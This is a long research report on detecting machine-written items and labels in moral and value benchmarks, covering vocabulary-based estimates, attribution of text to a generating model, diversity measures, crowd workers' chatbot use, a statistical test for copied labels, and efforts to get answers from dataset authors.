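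Liang and colleagues estimated that models had written or substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of sentences in peer reviews written after ChatGPT's release, depending on the conference. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant rise. Having ChatGPT correct only the grammar and typos in human reviews barely changed the estimate, but when a model expanded a short outline into a full review, the method counted the result as machine-written. Scenarios that a model expanded from human seeds also count as machine-written here.

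Real reviews, unlike the test mixtures, have no known answers. Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues (2025), in *Gen-Review*, point out that nobody can check whether a reviewer who wrote "meticulous" used a model, or whether the model wrote the whole review or only polished it. They therefore generated 81,850 reviews of papers submitted to one conference between 2018 and 2025, with separate prompts for positive, negative and neutral reviews. These reviews are known to be machine-written, but they all come from one product built on OpenAI's models, so a method that recognises them may still miss reviews produced with other tools and prompts. An auditor who tests a method on value datasets whose builders disclosed the models they used faces the same limitation, because builders who don't disclose their use of models may also use them differently.

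### Choosing the reference texts

The mixture method's estimate depends on the texts used to calculate *p* and *q*. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, compare two earlier studies that applied the method to computer-science abstracts from early 2024. One estimated 35 percent and the other 18 percent, a gap that Holzwarth and colleagues attribute to the models and prompts each team used to produce its machine text. *Beyond Via* (2026) instead includes several models and prompts in one mixture and estimates a share for each. This relies less on a single guess about the model and prompt, but many more unknowns must be estimated from the data.

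The choice of human reference text matters just as much. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, had GPT-4o mini rephrase abstracts from 2020 and built word tables from the originals and the rephrased versions. They applied these tables to papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. With one table for all fields and countries, the method classed 4.4 percent of the text as machine-like on average, and 17 percent in economics and management and in the arts, humanities and education. Using a separate table for each combination of country and field left the average about the same but reduced the standard deviation between groups from 5.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

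For moral items, the human reference should therefore match the benchmark's topic, format and period, just as it should for a detector. Liang and colleagues excluded technical terms that reviewers would use because of a paper's subject. An audit of a moral benchmark should likewise exclude words such as "honest" and "loyal", which a builder's choice of values can make common in any text. Ready-made word tables save this work but may be a poor match for moral items. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), for instance, uses tables built from computer-science abstracts published before November 2023 to measure machine text in both papers and peer reviews. If such tables were applied to moral dilemmas, much of the resulting estimate could reflect the difference between dilemmas and abstracts.

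### Counting excess words

The excess-vocabulary method needs no machine-written reference text. It compares how often a word appears now with how often it would have appeared if earlier trends had continued, as epidemiologists do to calculate excess deaths. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) applied the method to 15.1 million biomedical abstracts. It projected each word's 2021–2022 trend to 2024 and found that "delves" was 28 times as common as expected. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected. If nothing else made the word more popular, models must have processed at least 5.2 percent of the abstracts.

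Combining words raises this minimum. Kobak and colleagues got almost the same result from a set of 291 rare style words and a separate set of ten common ones, such as "crucial" and "insights", and report an average of 13.5 percent. Nearly all the excess words in 2024 were style words, whereas during the pandemic nearly all were content words, such as "respiratory".

The one-word formula above explains why these figures are minimums. Here *p* comes from the trend, but *q* is unknown. It can't be more than 1, however, so

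$$\alpha \geq \frac{r - p}{1 - p}.$$

Holzwarth and colleagues found "these" in 50 percent of biomedical abstracts from December 2025, when the trend predicted 33 percent. This implies that at least 25 percent (0.17/0.67) were machine-edited. The bound is very loose for a rare word. In the invented example, it would be 2.4 percent, although the true share is 30 percent. The researchers therefore searched for the set of words with the highest bound, usually one that nearly every machine-edited text would contain, and treated that bound as an estimate. For the same month, they estimated 68 percent for abstracts and 89 percent for full papers. The estimate is higher for full papers partly because one edited passage is enough for the whole paper to count. In random extracts of 255 words, it was 68 percent for discussion sections and 32 percent for methods sections.

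An estimate can be much higher than a minimum. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) calculated both for Korean abstracts from 2026 and got a minimum of 33 percent and an estimate of 72 percent. Lee also calculated the minimum for years before ChatGPT, when it should be zero, and found false excesses of up to 2.9 percentage points. Another check is to include words that models are not expected to overuse. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) compares the number of 2024 papers containing suspected marker words with the number predicted from earlier trends. The surplus was 5.9 to 11.2 percent of all papers that year, depending on the group of words, compared with 0.6 percent for "red", "blue" and "yellow".

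Value benchmarks don't offer enough data for this method. Röttger's catalogue lists only eight value datasets from before 2023, and they are too different to form a trend. The method could work on a source that keeps producing text, such as the Reddit forum behind the longer ETHICS scenarios. If excess words have become common in its posts, a benchmark that collects new posts will contain some machine-edited text even if its builders never used a model.

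### When the markers change

People also pick up words from models. Lee cites a study of podcasts and academic talks which found that words typical of ChatGPT, including "delve", abruptly became more common in spontaneous speech after its release. An excess of such words in written text therefore reflects both machine writing and human imitation. Kobak and colleagues can't separate the two but expect imitation to have a smaller and slower effect. Holzwarth and colleagues add that some people deliberately avoid these words, which lowers the count.

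In the Korean abstracts of 2026, a plain verb that had been growing less common appeared in 7.3 percent of texts with a rising marker and 12.7 percent of those without one. Lee takes this clustering as a sign that whole documents changed style together, which is harder to explain if writers adopted new words one at a time. A writer who had adopted the whole style would produce the same pattern, though. Short moral items contain too few markers for this test, but an auditor could apply it to batches of items by the same crowd worker if the released files identify workers.

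Markers also go out of date. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) tracks 17 of them in papers from a conference on human–computer interaction. By 2024, eleven were more than twice as common as in 2021–22. By 2026, only six of the 17 were above that threshold, and seven of the original eleven had fallen below their 2021–22 level. Newer models may have dropped these words, or authors may have learned to delete them. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (2026) describes a similar recent decline at two of three funding agencies and adds two other possible causes, a different mix of disciplines and changes in editorial practice, but its data can't separate the possible causes. A falling marker count is therefore poor evidence that people are using models less.

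Nakajima and Mizuno, whose detectors failed on some new models, measured the distances between the vocabularies of 23 model versions. The farther apart two versions were, the worse a detector trained on one worked on the other (rank correlation −0.85). A detector that used only word frequencies failed at the same points. Different companies' models from the same period often had similar vocabularies. For example, a detector trained on a late-2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5 percent of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3. For a benchmark from 2024, an auditor would therefore do better to build the machine reference with another model from that year than with the suspected company's latest model. Some older generators, such as the text-davinci-003 used for MoralChoice, are no longer available, so auditors have to take the reference text from published datasets.

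### Naming the generator

Models that resemble one another when compared with people can still be told apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on another 1,000 from each. It identified the right model 97.1 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. A classifier trained and tested on answers with their words in random order still reached 88.9 percent, so most of the signal is in the choice of words. Accuracy was still 91.4 percent after another model paraphrased the answers, but fell to 58.1 percent when they were summarised.

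Some conditions of this test favoured the classifier. The candidates were all known, and the classifier was trained on thousands of examples from each. The answers also kept their chatbot formatting, which alone gave 73.1 percent accuracy, whereas benchmark items are usually plain text. Limiting answers to 100 words mattered less, at least for a group of four smaller models, where accuracy fell from 96.3 to 93.0 percent.

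Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, retested this classifier under harder conditions, using texts of about 90 to 220 words from five model families and training only on the oldest of four versions in each family. They also introduced ATLAS, which adapts a language model to each family's writing and then finds which adapted model gives the text's tokens the highest probability.

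| What differed from the training data | Classifier accuracy | ATLAS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Kind of text | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Model version | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| Both | 65.3% | 74.3% |

Performance fell far less on a new kind of text than on text from a new model version. This is encouraging for audits of old benchmarks, where the candidate model versions are known, but less so for audits of new benchmarks.

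The latest general-purpose models can attribute text without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed them stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, without giving them a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 percent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight companies, accuracy was at most 35 percent. Opus 5.5 and its competitors usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude. Desai and colleagues suggest that some companies may train their models on the output of others. This is plausible because Sun and colleagues found that two models became much harder to tell apart after training on the same ChatGPT dialogues.

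An auditor can probably identify an unnamed generator in a benchmark if it is among the candidates and the reference texts come from the right version. Having thousands of items helps a great deal, because the auditor can count the classifier's prediction for each item as a vote. If a classifier with five candidates is right on only 40 percent of items and spreads its errors evenly, the true generator gets about 200 votes out of 500 and each of the others about 75. But more items don't correct an error that always goes the same way. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the candidates, the classifier attributed 82.8 percent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. The candidate with a large majority of the votes may therefore only be the one most similar to the real generator. Unless the auditor also allows the answer "none of these", the evidence supports only a result such as "closest to GPT-4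 among the six models tested".

Existing value datasets would make a good test of attribution. In *Right vs. Right*, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet wrote dilemmas from the same prompts, so a classifier can't tell them apart by topic or format. *RoleConflictBench* (2025), which tests how models handle conflicts between social roles, also has two versions, one written by GPT-4.1 and one by Gemini 2.5 Flash. *RoleConflictBench* added the second version to check whether GPT-4.1 did better on its own scenarios, and found that it did not. An auditor could use the two versions to measure how well attribution works on this kind of scenario.

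### Measuring variety

Models asked for hundreds of scenarios tend to repeat themselves, as text-davinci-003 did when Scherrer and colleagues gave it no examples. Self-BLEU measures repetition of wording. BLEU, which researchers developed to score translations, measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each of the *N* items against all the others and takes the average:

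$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{BLEU}\bigl(x_i, \{x_j : j \neq i\}\bigr).$$

A high score means low variety. The score also rises with the number of items, because each additional item adds sequences that can match, so an auditor should compare samples of equal size.

Self-BLEU misses repetition of ideas. "Ana finds a wallet on the bus" and "A commuter picks up someone's purse" share hardly any wording but present the same dilemma. For this an auditor can use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. If item *i* has embedding *e*ᵢ, the average similarity is

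$$S = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert},$$

where 1 means that all the embeddings point the same way. Recurring names and settings need no special measure, since the auditor can simply count them.

Some evidence suggests that machine text scores as more uniform. Sun and colleagues found that two answers to the same prompt shared more words when they came from the same model (an overlap score of 0.66) than when they came from different models (0.50). Liang and colleagues used embeddings to find the most and least typical review of each paper, and estimated a higher machine-written share among the most typical reviews.

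Variety alone doesn't show whether people or a machine wrote a dataset. WorldValuesBench would look extremely repetitive even though its questions come from a human survey, because it puts them into templates. *CAReDiO* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2026) criticises both human-made and model-made cultural datasets for redundancy and poor coverage. Its own method uses language models to generate and revise cultural questions and answers, and its selection score includes a reward for differing in meaning from the rest of the dataset. A synthetic dataset built this way could look more varied than one written by people. Variety is most informative when the auditor compares datasets with the same format and similar filtering. Even then, it works better as a reason to look closer than as an input to a numerical estimate.

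### When the dataset is not public

Sometimes the builders of a dataset release only a model trained on it or a chart based on it. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is possible to tell from such products that they were made using machine-written data. Their framework covers classifiers, text generators and statistical plots.

Metric-based auditing requires only that the auditor can query the released model. For a classifier, the auditor trains several reference classifiers for the same task, some on human text alone and others on data that includes machine text. The auditor then runs each one on a set of machine-written texts and records its average confidence in the correct labels. Classifiers trained on machine text tend to be more confident, so the auditor finds the threshold that best separates the two groups and checks which side the released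 classifier falls on. With 200 random queries, this method was right for 86.8 percent of classifiers and 88.0 percent of text generators.

Tuning-based auditing requires access to the model's internals. The auditor feeds the model numerical inputs instead of ordinary text, and a second classifier judges the outputs. The inputs and the classifier are optimised together until they separate the reference models well. Looking for the difference directly in the model's parameters was hardly better than guessing. The framework's other method, classification-based auditing, averaged 96.6 percent accuracy on plots.

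Wu and colleagues tested small fine-tuned classifiers on film reviews, news topics and spam, so nobody knows how well the approach would work on moral judgements. The approach also gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a share. Machine text could have made up any proportion of the training data for the reference classifiers that used it, so a positive result is compatible with a mostly human dataset. A positive result also wouldn't show who made the labels. For example, the classifier that grades answers for AMAeval was trained on machine-written reasoning with human grades. A positive result there would be correct about the text, but an auditor could easily misread it as evidence of machine labels.

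## Machine answers hidden in data collected from people

Benchmark builders may report in good faith that people wrote or labelled every item and still be wrong. Crowd workers can paste in a chatbot's answers, and forum users can post accounts of quarrels that a chatbot wrote or polished.

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three cases that people tend to confuse in debates about online surveys. In the first, a person uses a language model for some answers. In the second, a person gives a survey link to a program that fills in everything. In the third, a program holds its own account on a platform and takes on work with nobody involved. The first case puts a few machine answers among human ones, while in the other two all of a "worker's" answers can be machine-made. Nobody seems to have measured any of this for a moral or value benchmark, so the figures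 here come from surveys, summaries and other crowd work.

### Summaries on Mechanical Turk and Prolific

The first estimate dates from June 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They chose this task because it is laborious for people and easy for a model. They received 46 different summaries from 44 workers.

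GPTZero had caught only six of ten summaries that the researchers generated with ChatGPT, so they trained their own classifier. Its human examples came mainly from an earlier run of the same task, before ChatGPT existed, and its machine examples were 320 ChatGPT summaries. It correctly classified 99 percent of the summaries held back for testing. The classifier rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46 percent) as more likely than not to be machine-written, and 15 (33 percent) when the researchers required a probability of 98 percent. The published range of 33 to 46 percent reflects only the choice of threshold. With sampling error included, the range is 20 to 61 percent.

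A script also recorded keystrokes and pasting, which the classifier did not use. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier marked all five as human at the stricter threshold. This is only mildly reassuring, since five correct answers out of five are compatible with a false positive rate as high as 45 percent. Pasting alone was weak evidence of machine writing, because workers pasted something into the other 41 summaries, often parts of the abstract itself. Veselovsky and colleagues measured how much of each pasted summary matched the abstract. Thirteen had almost no overlap, and the classifier flagged ten of those.

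A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, they estimated that 33 to 35 percent of the summaries were machine-written, depending on how they turned the classifier's probabilities into a share. The classifier flagged 55 percent of summaries by workers who had copied text and 9 percent of those by other workers.

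They then randomly assigned 720 more workers to nine versions of the task. They asked some workers to use their own words, or explicitly asked them not to use models. For some, they showed the abstract as an image so that its text couldn't be copied, or disabled copying and pasting. The table shows the estimated share of machine-written summaries.

| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
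|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use models | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Asking workers directly not to use a model, and also making it harder to use one, cut the share of machine-written summaries by a little over 40 percent, but about one summary in six was still machine-written. Asking workers afterwards whether they used a model does not find all the rest. Veselovsky and colleagues identified 31 workers by strict signs of model use, such as an impossibly short completion time or leftover text from ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted it.

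The measures also had drawbacks. Among summaries classified as human, those by workers directly asked not to use models kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. Machine-written summaries kept more of these terms than human ones (40 percent compared with 31) and were more alike. A builder who screens crowdsourced scenarios for quality could therefore favour the machine-written ones.

### Newer estimates

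By 2025, suspected model use was far more common on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on both platforms in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using a model, who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted at least once for every open-ended question. They flagged four of 50 people on Prolific (8 percent) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84 percent). Some of those 41 may be the same person, since 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses. Xu and Malkin also ran two other versions of the survey on Prolific. They flagged one person in a longer version and nobody in a version that asked participants not to use AI, for a total of five of 150 Prolific participants.

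Fully automated respondents are a separate problem. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected automated agents in 11 to 16 percent of cases on Mechanical Turk and at most 1 percent elsewhere. Most of the detected agents behaved more like old-fashioned bots than like language models. A label from a bot that clicks at random is useless, but it doesn't count as a language model's label.

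*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. Across seven platforms, between 6 and 41 percent of participants failed its AI tests, compared with 2.4 percent of people tested in person. Some of the difference may come from carelessness among participants at home rather than from AI. Gordon works for Prolific and Rothschild used to advise it, which is a reason for some caution about their low figures, although those figures also cover Prolific's competitors.

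The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly agreed to share their chat histories and their records of completed studies. The researchers matched the two by time and had a language model judge whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. By this measure, it had done so in 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1 percent, with no detectable rise between December 2022 and February 2026. Errors in these judgments can't have hidden much more ChatGPT use, since only 1.8 percent of submissions overlapped with any ChatGPT message. The study could have missed more use of other AI services, because three-quarters of these workers also used them and the team didn't collect those histories.

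In the same data, 68 percent of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, and 5 percent of them accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions. The share of workers who use AI can therefore be very different from the share of answers written with it. Surveys that ask people about their habits measure the share of workers. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a finding that 34 percent of participants on one platform said they used models for open-ended questions. When Sehgal and colleagues asked a general sample of Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI for a study there, 11 percent said yes. People other than paid workers also use AI to answer surveys. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey about collecting data from crowds, nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

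The figure of 33 to 46 percent does not apply to crowd work in general. It now looks too low for written answers on Mechanical Turk and far too high for Prolific submissions overall. It may still be about right for long writing tasks on Prolific, but apparently nobody has repeated the summary task there since 2023. A benchmark builder who paid Mechanical Turk workers to write moral scenarios in 2025 could well have received mostly machine-written text.

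### From writing to clicking

Most people who contribute to a value benchmark just read a scenario and click "wrong" or "acceptable", which takes less time than opening a chatbot. This suggests that workers use models less for moral labels than for summaries, but some still use them for answers that require no writing. Among the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 53 percent involved choices, ratings or other answers from a fixed range, and 55 percent involved attitudes, preferences, evaluations or other personal answers. AI-assisted fixed-range answers therefore appeared in about 0.5 percent of all submissions. The rate among rating tasks could be higher, but Sehgal and colleagues don't report how many submissions asked for ratings.

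People who paste a model's text into one answer may still answer the other questions themselves. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice comprehension question that three leading chatbots answered correctly. Only 67 percent of suspected model users got it right, compared with 91 percent of the others, so many suspected users were probably clicking carelessly instead of asking a model. The suspected users also answered six of nine opinion questions differently from the others. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, compared with only eight of the 153 others, so much of the contrast may be due to differences between the two platforms.

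A worker who labels hundreds of similar items also has more reason to automate the job than someone who answers a ten-question survey once. One such worker can affect a large part of a dataset.

Builders usually collect several ratings per item and take the majority, which offers some protection. If a fraction *c* of all ratings come from models, independently of one another, the probability that at least three of five ratings on an item are machine-made is

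$$10c^3(1-c)^2 + 5c^4(1-c) + c^5.$$

At 1 percent, this happens to one item in 100,000. At 10 percent, it happens to about one in 120, at 33 percent to one in five, and at 84 percent to nearly all of them. The result is worse if the machine ratings cluster on the same items, as they would if a few heavy users each labelled the same batch. A minority of machine ratings can also decide an item on which the human raters are split.

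### Traces of a machine label

A bare "wrong" or "7 out of 10" has no writing style, so the detectors and word counts that work on text can't show whether a machine produced it. The only evidence left is the worker's behaviour, which benchmark builders have to record while they collect the data.

Pasting is the best sign of model use in written answers, but workers who answer by clicking have nothing to paste. They may still copy the scenario out of the page, but taking a screenshot instead leaves no such trace. Switching to another browser tab is a weaker sign. Xu and Malkin found that frequent switching classified 80 percent of participants correctly, but classifying nobody as a model user would have been correct for 77 percent. The number of mouse clicks hardly differed between suspected model users and the others. Suspected model users took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for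 the others, though this difference could be due to chance. The usual practice of removing the fastest participants would therefore not remove them.

A builder can add an open-ended question to a labelling task and use the answer to judge whether the worker is using a model. When Xu and Malkin asked for the shape of a red ball, 80 percent of suspected model users mentioned a sphere, while most of the others wrote "round" or "circle". When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist (several chose Alan Turing), compared with one of the 153 others. Such questions identify workers who use models somewhere in the task, but not which labels, if any, came from a model.

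Disabling copying and pasting can backfire. With both disabled on Mechanical Turk, 29 percent of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Another 14 percent or so had no keystroke records, possibly because they had switched off the recording script.

### A statistical test without correct answers

Agreement between workers is the usual check on labels, but it can fail when workers copy their labels from a model. Two workers who copy the same model agree almost perfectly, so they look like the most reliable people in the dataset.

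Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a test that gives no credit for agreement a model could explain. The researcher first has a model label the items and groups them by its answer. Within each group, the test compares how often two workers agree on the same item with how often their answers match on two different items. For a question with two options, a worker's score is

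$$\text{score} = \Pr(\text{agree on the same item}) - \Pr(\text{agree across different items}),$$

averaged over the groups. With more than two options, the test must first learn which answers go together. For answers *h* and *l* from two workers and model label *k*, it calculates

$$\Delta_{h,l,k} = P(h,l \mid k) - P(h \mid k)\,P(l \mid k),$$

and treats *h* and *l* as agreeing if the result is positive, meaning that the pair occurs more often than chance would produce.

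Suppose people answer "wrong" 70 percent of the time on scenarios the model labels "wrong", and two people give the same answer to a scenario 74 percent of the time. These invented numbers give the following scores.

| Pair of workers | Agree on the same item | Agree across different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 74% | 58% | 0.16 |
| One person and one who copies the model | 70% | 70% | 0 |
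| Two who copy the model | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Simple agreement barely distinguishes a person from a copier (74 and 70 percent) and ranks a pair of copiers highest. The score distinguishes people from copiers because people notice details of a scenario that the model's label doesn't reflect, and other people notice the same details.

A model gives slightly different answers each time, so copiers can share information that the researcher's run of the model lacks. Zhang and colleagues proved that the test still works against workers who simply copy a model or guess on some items, as long as people remain more strongly correlated with one another than copiers are with people or other copiers. They checked this condition on labels for offensive comments and on preferences between chatbot answers, using five models. It generally held when the researcher and the copiers used the same model, but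 could fail when they used different ones. The test is also not guaranteed to work against a worker who forms an opinion and then blends it with the model's answer.

To measure accuracy, they replaced up to 20 percent of the workers in these datasets with simulated copiers of GPT-4, and added others who guessed or favoured the most common answer. On the preference data, the test ranked a genuine worker above a simulated cheat 85 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the same method without the model's labels. For hateful, offensive and toxic comments, the gain was only one or two percentage points. Some genuine workers still scored lower than the average cheat. (Some of the "genuine" workers may of course have been cheating as well.)

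To use the test on a value benchmark, an auditor would need each worker's individual answers, several workers per item and a good guess about which model was used. The items must also be ones people disagree on. If everyone agrees with the model that a murder is wrong, honest workers' answers add no information to the model's label, so those workers also score zero. The test ranks workers by how suspicious their answers are, but it doesn't estimate what share of the answers is machine-written.

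### How human and model labels differ overall

Human and model judgments also differ most on contested items. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 1,618 Reddit dilemmas, each judged by many users. For each dilemma, they asked a model for as many verdicts as people had given and compared the shares that found the behaviour acceptable. The shares were close where people largely agreed. Across all dilemmas, they differed by an average of 25 percentage points for the best single models. Where people were almost evenly split, the difference was about 34 points for GPT models, and even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

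The models also drew on a narrower range of values in their reasons. Their ten most common values made up 82 percent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35 percent for the ten most common human values.

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, found that language models label text as moral more readily than people do. They used more than 100,000 tweets, news passages and Reddit comments that people had labelled for the concerns of Moral Foundations Theory, such as care and loyalty. Because the true labels are unknown, a Bayesian model estimated them together with each annotator's error rates, treating a language model as one more annotator. On average, people missed 53 percent of the moral content and the language models missed 19 percent. The language models also labelled moral content where there was none slightly more often (16 percent compared with 10). At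 these rates, if a fifth of the texts expressed a given concern, people would mark about 18 percent of texts as expressing it and language models about 29 percent.

An auditor could look for too little disagreement on hard dilemmas and too many texts marked as moral. In principle, the one-word formula for estimating a machine-written share also applies here. If people mark 18 percent of texts as moral, models mark 29 percent and a dataset has 20 percent marked, the estimated machine share would be (20 − 18)/(29 − 18), or about 18 percent. But if broader instructions had led people to mark 20 percent of the texts in that dataset, the true share would be zero.

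Such differences are not proof of machine answers, because groups of people also differ from one another. In the data that Skorski and Landowska used, chance-corrected agreement on individual concerns was 0.33 to 0.44 among crowd workers and 0.52 to 0.83 among trained coders, so unusually consistent labels may only reflect good training. They may also result from filtering for agreement, as in ETHICS. Machine labels can also vary. Russo and colleagues brought the spread of a model's verdicts much closer to that of people's by prompting it with values drawn from human answers, and a crowd using several chatbots would disagree more than one model does with itself.

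In a fairer comparison, supervised people and several candidate models would relabel a sample of the same items under the original instructions. If the published labels were much closer to one model's labels than to the new human labels, especially on contested items, that would be good grounds for questioning the benchmark's builders, though it would not show which individual labels came from a machine.

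### Posts taken from forums

Several moral benchmarks draw on r/AmItheAsshole, the Reddit forum that supplied the longer ETHICS scenarios. No one has reliably measured how much of the forum's text is machine-written.

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025), the largest study of machine-written text on Reddit, used the detector Fast-DetectGPT on posts and comments from 51 forums between 2022 and 2024. One was r/AITAH, which is similar to r/AmItheAsshole but has looser moderation. The study included only texts of at least 250 tokens and set a very strict threshold for flagging them. Machine-written comments were rare in most forums and months, with a peak of 8.5 percent in r/teenagers, but the main results give no separate figure for r/AITAH. A slightly looser threshold doubled the estimate. La Cava and colleagues call their estimate conservative, and it is in the sense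 that the detector misses some machine text. But the detector also flagged comments in r/teenagers from before ChatGPT's release. La Cava and colleagues attribute these to cruder text generators, but some could be false alarms, to which Fast-DetectGPT is prone. They also cite an earlier estimate that 2.5 percent of Reddit posts up to July 2024 were machine-written.

The only count found for r/AmItheAsshole is unusable. Datomancer's *How Much of Reddit Is Just AI Slop* (2025) reports that 23 percent of the year's top posts are potentially machine-written, but that figure combines 46 posts scored as likely AI (5 percent of the 996 examined) with 188 scored as unclear. The score depends almost entirely on quotation marks and dashes, and the blogger had tested it on one human and one machine story written for the purpose. Stan Ventures' *AI Slop Is Ruining Reddit for Everyone, Say Moderators*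 repeats moderators' guess that nearly half of submissions are written or "enhanced" by AI, which includes the use of spelling and grammar tools.

The items in a forum benchmark are probably more exposed to machine text than the labels, because the items come from posts and the labels from votes or replies. The detector company Pangram analysed roughly a million posts that users of its browser extension had scrolled past on five platforms. According to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*, 98 percent of the Reddit replies were human-written, while standalone posts contained machine text far more often. The users volunteered their data and may not read typical forums. The analysis also left out texts under 50 words, which would include many short verdicts.

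Text collected from other websites may also be machine-written. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship in 10 percent of English-language pages sampled in July 2026, and in more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release.

The date of the posts matters more than the date of the benchmark. ETHICS appeared in 2020, so its forum posts and crowd labels predate ChatGPT. So do the three collections that Skorski and Landowska used, from 2020 to 2022, and the other value datasets in Röttger's catalogue from before 2023. Posts from 2019 are just as safe in a benchmark published in 2026, provided that nobody has since rewritten them. The dilemmas that Russo and colleagues collected date from July to December 2024, so any of the original posts could have been machine-written. This doesn't affect the count of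 machine-written items, because they had GPT-4o mini reword every dilemma before using it.

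## Asking dataset authors and checking released files

A benchmark's creators can often answer questions that an auditor can't settle from the paper or with a detector. Whoever wrote that 2,000 scenarios "were annotated using GPT-4 and verified" presumably knows who verified them and whether that person could change a label. Scherrer and colleagues could confirm that MoralChoice has 1,367 items, not 1,767. But creators know much less about work they paid strangers to do or took from someone else's dataset.

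| Open question | What builders can usually answer | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Which items did a model write? | All of it, if they kept the raw output | A column showing how each item was made |
| Which model and version? | The product, but not always the version | The model name in a generation script |
| What did people change? | The procedure, but seldom the number of edits | Drafts to compare with the published items |
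| Who made the labels? | Whom they hired or which model they ran | Separate ratings from each annotator |
| Did crowd workers use a chatbot? | Very little, unless they recorded behaviour | Records of pasting and timing |
| Who wrote the borrowed items? | Only what the earlier builders reported | The earlier dataset's files |

### How many authors reply

Nobody seems to have asked the builders of value benchmarks who or what wrote their items. The closest precedent is an attempt to repeat earlier studies in which people judged the output of language systems. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, found 116 suitable papers from 2018 to 2022, but fewer than 5 percent came with enough public information to repeat the study. The team emailed an author of each paper, and 45 replied. Of those, 16 couldn't send the material, eight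 stopped answering and 20 gave enough detail to continue. The team excluded the remaining paper as too different. After several more rounds of questions, they had complete information for 15 papers, or 13 percent of the 116.

When authors replied but couldn't help, the most common reason was that they had left their position, usually as a graduate student, and nobody had kept the files. Some company researchers couldn't share information for business reasons. Both problems could affect value benchmarks, since every dataset in the *SafetyPrompts* review is now at least about two years old.

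Researchers in medicine and neuroscience have made similar requests. Müller, Ficco and colleagues (2026) asked for unpublished results and other details of brain-imaging studies (*A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses*). *Impact of contacting study authors to obtain additional data for systematic reviews* (2014) describes requests for data missing from studies of liver disease. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) wrote to authors who had promised in their papers to share their data (*Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*).

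| Request | Number sent | Replies | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluations, Belz and colleagues | 116 | 45 (39%) | 20 (17%) |
| Brain imaging, Müller and colleagues | 377 | 195 (52%) | 109 (29%) |
| Liver disease, *Impact of contacting study authors to obtain additional data for systematic reviews* | 66 | 45 (68%) | 28 (42%) |
| Promised data, Gabelica and colleagues | 1,792 | 254 (14%) | 122 (7%) |

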